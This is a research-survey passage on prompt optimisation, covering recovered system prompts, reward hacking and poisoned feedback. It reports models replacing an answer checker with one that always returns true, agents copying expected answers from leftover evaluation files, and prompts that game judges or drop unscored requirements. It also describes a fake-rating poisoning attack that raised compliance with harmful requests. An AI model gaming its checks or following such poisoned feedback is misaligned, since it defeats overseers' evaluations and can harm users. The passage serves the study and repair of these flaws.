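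Their own method, SALVE, begins with a soft prompt, a block of numbers that gradient descent can adjust, used in place of the prompt's words. SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words, and builds the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data. The table compares SALVE with three other methods on Qwen2.5-7B, over 20 attempts with four animals. The last column shows how often the model names the target animal as its favourite when given the recovered prompt.

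| Prompt | Loss (lower is better) | Recovered prompts that name the animal | Model prefers the animal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | | 4 |
| The teacher's original | 0.410 | | 98 |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9 |
| GBDA, a search over tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9 |
| LARGO, an earlier method with soft prompts | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88 |

The last two columns rise together. If prompts that named the animal worked as well as the original, and the others produced the preference 8% of the time, LARGO would average about 40% and SALVE about 89%. The actual averages are 38% and 88%, so these models apparently responded to what the prompts meant.

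GBDA's prompts are gibberish. They predict the numbers almost as well as LARGO's, but they hardly change the model's favourite animal. Two texts can therefore score almost equally well on the data used for the search and lead to different behaviour elsewhere, so it is risky to rely on the score alone.

Sanitisation also suggests that models follow the meaning of a prompt, since deleting the description of a hack usually reduces the hack. But models follow some instructions better than others. The puzzle-solving model in Melcer and colleagues' study followed a blunt false claim more reliably than mild, accurate advice, and a prompt can retain a format instruction that the model disobeys. Readers can therefore learn the intended behaviour from an instruction, but they have to test the model to find out how often it complies.

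### What the model would do anyway

An optimised prompt may omit something the model already does, because an instruction to do it would not raise the score. If the shop's model listed all three labels for 80% of messages with the starting prompt, it would already be getting most of the points available from the flaw. The optimised prompt might then contain only sensible advice about refunds, and a reader could not tell from it that the model usually exploits the flaw.

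In an early version of Word Chain, Biddulph and Carroll asked the model to explain "with a ruthlessly critical eye" how strong each phrase was. Even before optimisation, the model often wrote no criticism, so the optimised prompts didn't need to discourage it. The researchers then asked the model to list as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. They conclude that testing whether a task encourages hacking may require starting with a model that doesn't already hack.

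Training can also leave a model with behaviour that appears only with certain prompts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write programs for number puzzles. A sentence in the training prompt described a loophole, which was to replace the function that checks the answer with one that always returns "true". Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, came to use the loophole nearly 100% of the time, but almost entirely stopped when the researchers deleted that sentence at test time.

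The deletion resembles sanitisation, and it worked even though training had changed the weights. But the weights still contained the ability and the habit of using it when a prompt mentioned the loophole. Someone reading the cleaned prompt would see no sign of either. If a prompt optimiser later added a sentence about the checking function for an innocent reason, that sentence might trigger the habit again, much as the line about a logic engine made Biddulph and Carroll's model copy answers.

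Because the weights stay fixed, comparing the old and new prompts shows what optimisation changed. But the model's behaviour also depends on what it learned before optimisation, which the comparison does not show. Developers can measure this earlier behaviour by running the model with the starting prompt, although they will find only what their test inputs bring out.

### What reinforcement learning finds and prompts leave out

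In two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt scored as high as the models trained with reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll think some strategies may be hard to put into words. The E-SPL researchers also expect that part of what training teaches will never fit in a prompt. The gap limits what people can conclude about a trained model from a prompt optimised on the same task, because the missing part could be a legitimate skill or another way of exploiting the score.

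Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by giving GEPA example answers from a teacher model already trained on the task with reinforcement learning. This improved the optimised prompts even when the examples left out the teacher's reasoning. Developers could therefore use an optimised prompt as a readable hypothesis about what a trained model learned, even if the model writes no reasoning or nobody can follow its reasoning.

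Suppose the starting prompt scores 40, the prompt written with the teacher's help scores 70 and the teacher scores 90. The prompt then accounts for 30 of the 50 points that training added. But even equal scores would not prove that the prompted model and the teacher use the same strategy. To test that, researchers would have to compare the two models' answers to the same inputs, especially unusual ones.

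Biddulph and Carroll expect further work to improve the performance of such methods. One of their suggestions, training the optimiser model itself with reinforcement learning, could undermine the readability that makes the prompts useful. They don't expect GEPA to produce gibberish unless someone trains the optimiser to write it. But training only on scores could also lead to gibberish, as it did with RLPrompt, so the optimiser would probably also need a reward for clear writing.

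Another suggestion is to optimise both the model's prompts and the program that calls the model. Biddulph and Carroll use the term "legible learning" for any method that stores what it learns in a form people can read. A program can express strategies that are awkward to put in a prompt, such as checking an answer three times, but reviewers have to be able to read code.

### Looking for flaws in training tasks

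Biddulph and Carroll propose using their method to find exploits in a task before anyone trains a model on it. A developer would optimise a prompt, read it for exploits and repair the task. A prompt optimised on Hinted MMLU would show that the training data contain hints that need removing, and one optimised on Word Chain would show that the grader should not see the model's comments on its own work. Later models would then have fewer chances to learn the exploits.

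One clear description of a real exploit in the optimised prompt is enough to justify repairing the task, even if the prompt leaves out others. A prompt that describes no exploits is much weaker evidence that the task is sound, because the model may already have been exploiting a flaw before the prompt was optimised, or the optimiser may have missed it. Repeating the search from different random starts would give the optimiser more chances to find flaws.

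The prompts can also show which behaviours a task rewards besides hacking. In Targeted Sycophancy, they often included advice to refer sceptical users to mental health professionals. This matched a scoring criterion that rewarded suggesting that these users talk to a human.

Optimised prompts have revealed unplanned strategies in other experiments too. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* reprints part of GEPA's long prompt for command-line tasks, which includes phrases such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL" that the test program looks for in the output. An agent that ran the statistical software properly would probably produce those phrases anyway, but an agent could also just print them, and the prompt doesn't show which happened. Developers can still learn from the prompt that the test relies on matching phrases, and could then replace the matching with a stricter check.

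In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents could use a designated channel to ask for information they lacked. Some of the prompts that GEPA wrote for two Qwen models instead contained rules for predicting the answer from features the agents could already see. The agents made successful decisions without relying on the channel. Anyone reading the prompts could see how they did it, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

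A prompt search can find many of the same kinds of loopholes as reinforcement learning, but even if it finds none in a task, the task may still have flaws that training would exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compared methods for finding loopholes in three sets of regulations. On historical regulations, reinforcement learning had a recall of 61.3% and EvoPrompt, a prompt search method, had 53.4%. The two were about level on synthetic regulations, at 52.0% and 52.4%, and EvoPrompt led on fictional ones, 59.5% to 52.1%. But when the reinforcement learning used only historical regulations, the best version of the trained model gained more than 15 points on each of the other two sets and beat EvoPrompt on both.

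In the search for the teacher's prompt, OPRO's optimiser, GPT-5.4 mini, read examples of the number sequences and wrote prompts about being a strict solver of numerical puzzles. These were sensible given the data, but none mentioned an animal. GEPA and other optimisers that learn by reading are likely to have the same difficulty when nothing in the examples hints at the cause. This does little harm if the model's weights stay fixed, because a trait that never enters the prompt can't come from it. It matters much more when developers rely on the text to warn them about what training on the same data would do.

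A recovered prompt can also describe a trait that training does not pass on. Hu and colleagues found that SALVE identified the teacher's trait from some datasets even though models trained on those datasets did not show it. They suspected that the usual training method was poorly suited to learning the contents of a system prompt. When they trained only the table that turns tokens into numbers, or added meaningless tokens to the system prompt during training, the trait appeared even in models that had not shown it before.

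## What happens when the score or the feedback is wrong?

Unlike Biddulph and Carroll, most developers don't know where their scores are flawed. A score may reward something slightly different from what the developer wants, or leave out requirements in the prompt. In some systems, an outsider can also tamper with the score.

### Prompt hacking

Singhal and colleagues use the term "prompt hacking" for optimised prompts that game the evaluation criteria. They noticed it while testing PrefPO, their method for improving prompts. PrefPO needs only a starting prompt and criteria in ordinary language. If the developer supplies only one prompt, a model first writes a second version. In each round, PrefPO picks two prompts at random from a pool, and a model called the discriminator compares their outputs using the criteria, without seeing the prompts. PrefPO then rewrites the losing prompt and adds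 the new version to the pool.

Singhal and colleagues compared PrefPO with TextGrad on the same 148 writing tasks they used to measure prompt hygiene. One task required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's prompt asked for exactly 65. A model that miscounts will probably still write more than 50, but the user gets a longer text than the task called for. Other hacks lowered a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the task allowed. If the shop limited replies to 100 words, an optimiser might lower the limit to 40. Every reply would pass the length check, but some would leave out how to return the kettle.

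These hacks are milder than most of the reward hacking described earlier, because the output still meets the stated criteria. For example, a text of 65 sentences satisfies a requirement of at least 50. They damage qualities that the criteria don't mention, such as completeness or natural style.

### How reliable is the hacking judge?

To count the hacks, Singhal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read each prompt with its criteria three times and took the majority verdict. Besides the 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's mentioned earlier, it flagged 31% of PrefPO-Minimal's and 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts. One of the original prompts asked for startup ideas for developing regions and required an answer in English. GPT-4.1 treated the language requirement as a possible hack because it wasn't among the criteria.

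All three verdicts agreed for 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's, so the judge was fairly consistent. But a judge can make the same mistake three times, and no humans checked this judge's verdicts. Singhal and colleagues recommend relying more on the differences between methods than on the absolute rates.

Even the differences may partly reflect prompt length. The judge had to check every line for extra restrictions, so a longer prompt gave it more opportunities to find one. Suppose that each stretch of text as long as the original prompt has an independent 12.8% chance of triggering a flag. A prompt k times as long would then trigger one with probability

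1 − 0.872ᵏ.

With the average lengths given earlier, this comes to 26% for PrefPO-Minimal (k = 2.2), compared with a reported 31%; 47% for PrefPO (k = 4.7), compared with 37%; and 87% for TextGrad (k = 14.7), compared with 86%. The calculation is crude because it assumes every prompt has the average length, and TextGrad's extra text does contain real hacks, such as the 65 sentences. Still, a judge that raised only false alarms could have produced roughly the reported rates, so people would need to check a sample of the verdicts.

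The judge also flagged prompts for unnecessary restrictions on structure or format without seeing the outputs. Its results therefore show how common such restrictions were, but not how much they harmed the writing.

### When the optimiser learns to please a judge

A model judge causes more trouble when the search relies on its scores. In one experiment in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge scored a model's explanations of its answers and gave much higher scores to those containing certain technical terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The score rose, although the passage added no meaning.

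The developers had tuned that system's judge on 15 software directories, where it matched people's labels for 12 (80%). On the full set of 54, it matched only 28 (51.9%). If the 54 include the original 15, the judge matched 16 of the other 39 (41%). Tuning a judge on a few examples creates the same selection bias as tuning a prompt on them.

The same paper reports a cruder failure in early runs, in which agents opened files left over from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers. A better judge would not have prevented this, because the copied answers matched the expected ones exactly.

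A discriminator can also mislead the optimiser because it can't identify the right answer. Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on questions about which person a pronoun refers to. Without the correct answers, the discriminator picked the better prompt only 42% to 54% of the time, even with ties counted as correct, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. With 50 labelled examples, it picked the better prompt 90% of the time, and the average rewrite raised accuracy by 10.7 points.

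On the writing tasks, the discriminator was right 82% of the time without any labels, because a model can check for a required last line by reading the text. A discriminator can't work out the shop's refund rule from the outputs alone, so that rule is more like the pronoun questions.

### Requirements nobody scored

Suppose the shop's prompt also requires every reply to quote the order number, but the metric checks only the label. The optimiser can then drop that requirement without lowering its score. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether this happens in practice. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs, but recorded these in their own code repository rather than with an outside registry.

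They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad three times each on three tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the prompts. For the two question-answering tasks, HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, the starting prompt contained these requirements:

- Format: reply with a single JSON object (a machine-readable list of named fields) and nothing else.
- Citations, on HotpotQA only: list the titles of the supporting paragraphs, using only titles from the input.
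- Abstention: answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the input doesn't contain enough information.
- Length: keep the answer to at most 20 words.

The optimisers received only the target score, the share of answerable questions where the answer exactly matched the expected one. Ordinary code checked the other requirements, so the results don't depend on a model judge. The third task, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions about its output.

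Han and Kim compared each test item under the old and new prompts. A new violation is an item that met a requirement before optimisation and breaks it afterwards, and a repair is the reverse. Then

net regression = (new violations − repairs) / number of test items.

If the shop's new prompt dropped the order number from 12 of 100 replies and added it to 5 that had lacked it, the net regression would be 7%. To measure noise, Han and Kim also ran the starting prompt twice, and new violations between the two runs never exceeded 0.7%.

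By the preregistered measure, all three optimisers did substantial damage on HotpotQA. Exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, but citations regressed by a net 11 to 42 points. The model also seemed to abstain correctly on fewer unanswerable questions, down from 89.3% to between 22.2% and 58.0%.

### A limit of 200 tokens

Han and Kim noticed that violations of different requirements rose and fell together, which suggested a single cause. The optimised prompts had led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object. The experiment capped each output at 200 tokens, so many responses ended before the object appeared. The preregistered rules counted a response with no object as violating every content requirement that applied to it. Such responses accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations.

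They then ran the same prompts on HotpotQA with a cap of 1,024 tokens. In the table, a negative net regression means fewer violations than with the starting prompt.

| HotpotQA (%) | Output cap | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| Responses with no JSON object | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
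| Responses with no JSON object | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net regression, citations | 200 | | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Net regression, citations | 1,024 | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Net regression, length | 200 | | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |
| Net regression, length | 1,024 | | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

With more room, the model cited sources slightly better than before and abstained about as often. MIPROv2 went from the weakest of the three optimisers to the strongest, so the cap had also distorted the comparison between methods.

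The same cap applied during optimisation, so the optimisers selected these prompts even though truncation reduced the number of correct answers. Reasoning first presumably helped on enough questions to outweigh the lost responses, although Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately.

At 1,024 tokens, the optimised prompts still broke one requirement, because 26% to 62% of their responses had reasoning before the JSON object, compared with 2.7% for the starting prompt. The starting prompt produced a formatting marker around the object in 370 of 450 responses, but software can easily remove that. Software that searches a response for the object will work with either kind of prompt, but software that expects only the object will reject every response that begins with reasoning. Exact match won't detect this failure because the metric also searches for the object.

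Checking whether the requirements were still in the prompt would not have revealed the increase in violations. The key phrase survived in 61 of 63 cases, but violations increased in 27 of those 61. The check looked only for that phrase, so it may have missed other sentences in the new prompts that weakened or contradicted it.

The other tasks showed little damage. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35.0% to between 72.0% and 78.0%, and the model was slightly less likely to answer when it should have abstained. On IFEval, the starting prompt already scored 90.8%, and optimisation changed almost nothing.

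The study therefore doesn't support the general claim that optimisers worsen whatever the score doesn't measure. It can't rule out small effects, though, because Han and Kim estimate that with so few runs they could reliably detect only a net regression of about 15 points or more. They also examined truncation after seeing the results, used one task model, and gave each optimiser at most 500 rollouts, well below the budgets in the original papers.

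### Could a gate have prevented the damage?

Han and Kim also tested two gates, rules that block or penalise prompts for breaking unscored requirements. A gate succeeded if it at least halved the new violations and lowered the target score by no more than one point. Neither gate met this standard on the question-answering tasks.

After the search, the selection gate retested the top three prompts from each run and rejected any with a net regression on any requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 candidates, so every run ended with the starting prompt. On SQuAD 2.0 it kept an optimised prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match was 49.7% to 61.2%, well below the scores without a gate.

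A rule that allows no net regression is very strict, because one unlucky item can cause a good prompt to be rejected. In three of the HotpotQA runs, even the starting prompt failed when the gate compared it with an earlier run of itself. If a harmless rewrite had a 30% chance of showing a small loss on each of four independent requirements, it would pass only 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time. STEVE's acceptance test avoids this by weighing losses against gains, but somebody then has to decide how many additional correct answers make up for a lost citation.

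The second gate operated during the search. It gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement and sent the optimiser a note of the violation. On HotpotQA, this raised the share of responses in the exact required format from 19.2% to 73.7% for GEPA and from 63.6% to 78.4% for TextGrad, but exact match fell by 6 and 14 points respectively. MIPROv2 kept the starting prompt in all six of its runs on the two tasks, even though that prompt broke the format rule so often that it scored close to zero under this gate. Han and Kim did not find out why.

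When they retested the gated prompts at 1,024 tokens, GEPA scored 54.9% and TextGrad 42.8%, still below the 62.2% and 54.9% without the gate. For a developer whose software can find the JSON object in a longer response, raising the token cap worked much better than either gate. Neither gate could have led to this fix, because both act only on the prompt.

### Poisoned feedback

In the examples so far, the people running the search wanted it to work. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker could do by interfering with it. They published the study at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

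The attacker in their experiments can't change the model's weights or the optimiser's code, but may be able to send requests that end up in the training data or to influence the scores. Developers could be exposed to the first attack if they optimise on customers' messages that they leave unread for privacy reasons, and to the second if they buy their scores from an outside service.

Zhao and colleagues used TextGrad, with GPT-4.1 as both task model and optimiser, and started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." In most runs, all the training requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Over 50 steps, they tracked attack success, the share of 300 other harmful requests that the model complied with. The table shows the rise from the starting value, 7% or 8%, to the highest value reached.

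| What the attacker supplies | What the score measures | Change in attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Helpfulness | −2 |
| Harmful requests | Helpfulness, from another scoring model | +16 |
| Harmful requests | Correctness | +18 |
| Harmful requests and the scores | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | +48 |
| Harmful requests with fake ratings | Helpfulness | +23 |
| Harmful requests with fake ratings | Correctness | +48 |

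With the default helpfulness score, harmful requests alone made the model slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimiser instructed the model to put safety first. Replacing the scores did far more damage. When the researchers repeated that attack with Trace instead of TextGrad, the increase was 45 points.

The second and third rows qualify the finding that feedback matters more than requests. In those runs nobody tampered with the scores, yet attack success rose by 16 and 18 points. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that their default score unintentionally discouraged harmful answers because it mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. The developer's own choice of score can therefore leave a system open to attack.

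In the fake-reward attack, the attacker has no access to the real scores but adds fake ratings to the text of their requests. The optimiser processes requests and scores together, so it treats the fake ratings as real feedback. Attack success rose by 23 points, and by 10 points when only a tenth of the training requests were poisoned and most of the rest were harmless.

The defence, called highlighting, marks where each user's text begins and ends so that the optimiser can distinguish a request from its score. It cut the increase in attack success from 23 points to 7 without lowering the helpfulness score, but attack success still peaked at 15%, about twice its starting value.

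Zhao and colleagues suggest that a falling score could warn developers of an attack. The average helpfulness score was 0.61 without the fake-reward attack and 0.57 with it. But when a tenth of the requests were poisoned, the average was 0.60, and few developers would notice a difference that small. They also don't report how much scores vary between runs for their main results, so even a drop of 0.04 might be hard to recognise as an attack.

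### What the safeguards catch and miss

If the shop adds the order number to its metric, the optimiser can no longer drop the number without lowering the score. But the optimiser can also overshoot each new check. TextGrad's prompt required 65 sentences because the number of sentences was one of the criteria. Adding checks also doesn't help with requirements that nobody has thought of. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* calls for evidence of quality that is independent of the optimised score. For example, the shop could have an employee grade some replies that are never used in the search.

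Comparing the old and new prompts item by item can reveal damage that an average hides. Someone then has to read the broken outputs, because in the HotpotQA results a count of violations alone would have made it look as if the model had become worse at citing sources. The comparison also covers only the items in the test set, so a poisoned prompt that made the shop's model comply with harmful requests could pass if every test message was about kettles.

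Restricting who can supply feedback makes it harder to replace the scores. If the shop used customers' ratings, people who wanted refunds could give full marks only when the model answered "refund". Accepting ratings only from employees would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop fake ratings inside the messages, so highlighting is also necessary. It also doesn't help when a genuine score is badly chosen, as the correctness score was. Zhao and colleagues suggest using several independent scores and investigating when they disagree, but they did not test this.

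A person who read the final prompts would probably have caught the poisoned ones in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, since some openly told the model to minimise refusals. An inflated sentence count is harder to spot, because a reader would need the original criteria to see that 65 should have been 50. Singhal and colleagues warn that hacked prompts look reasonable.

A developer who only read the prompt would probably have missed the fault that Han and Kim found, because the instruction to return only a JSON object was usually still there. Running the prompt under the product's real output limit would have exposed the fault quickly. TextGrad's prompts had the fewest truncated responses, but even with those, a developer who checked 20 independent outputs would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one cut off before the answer.
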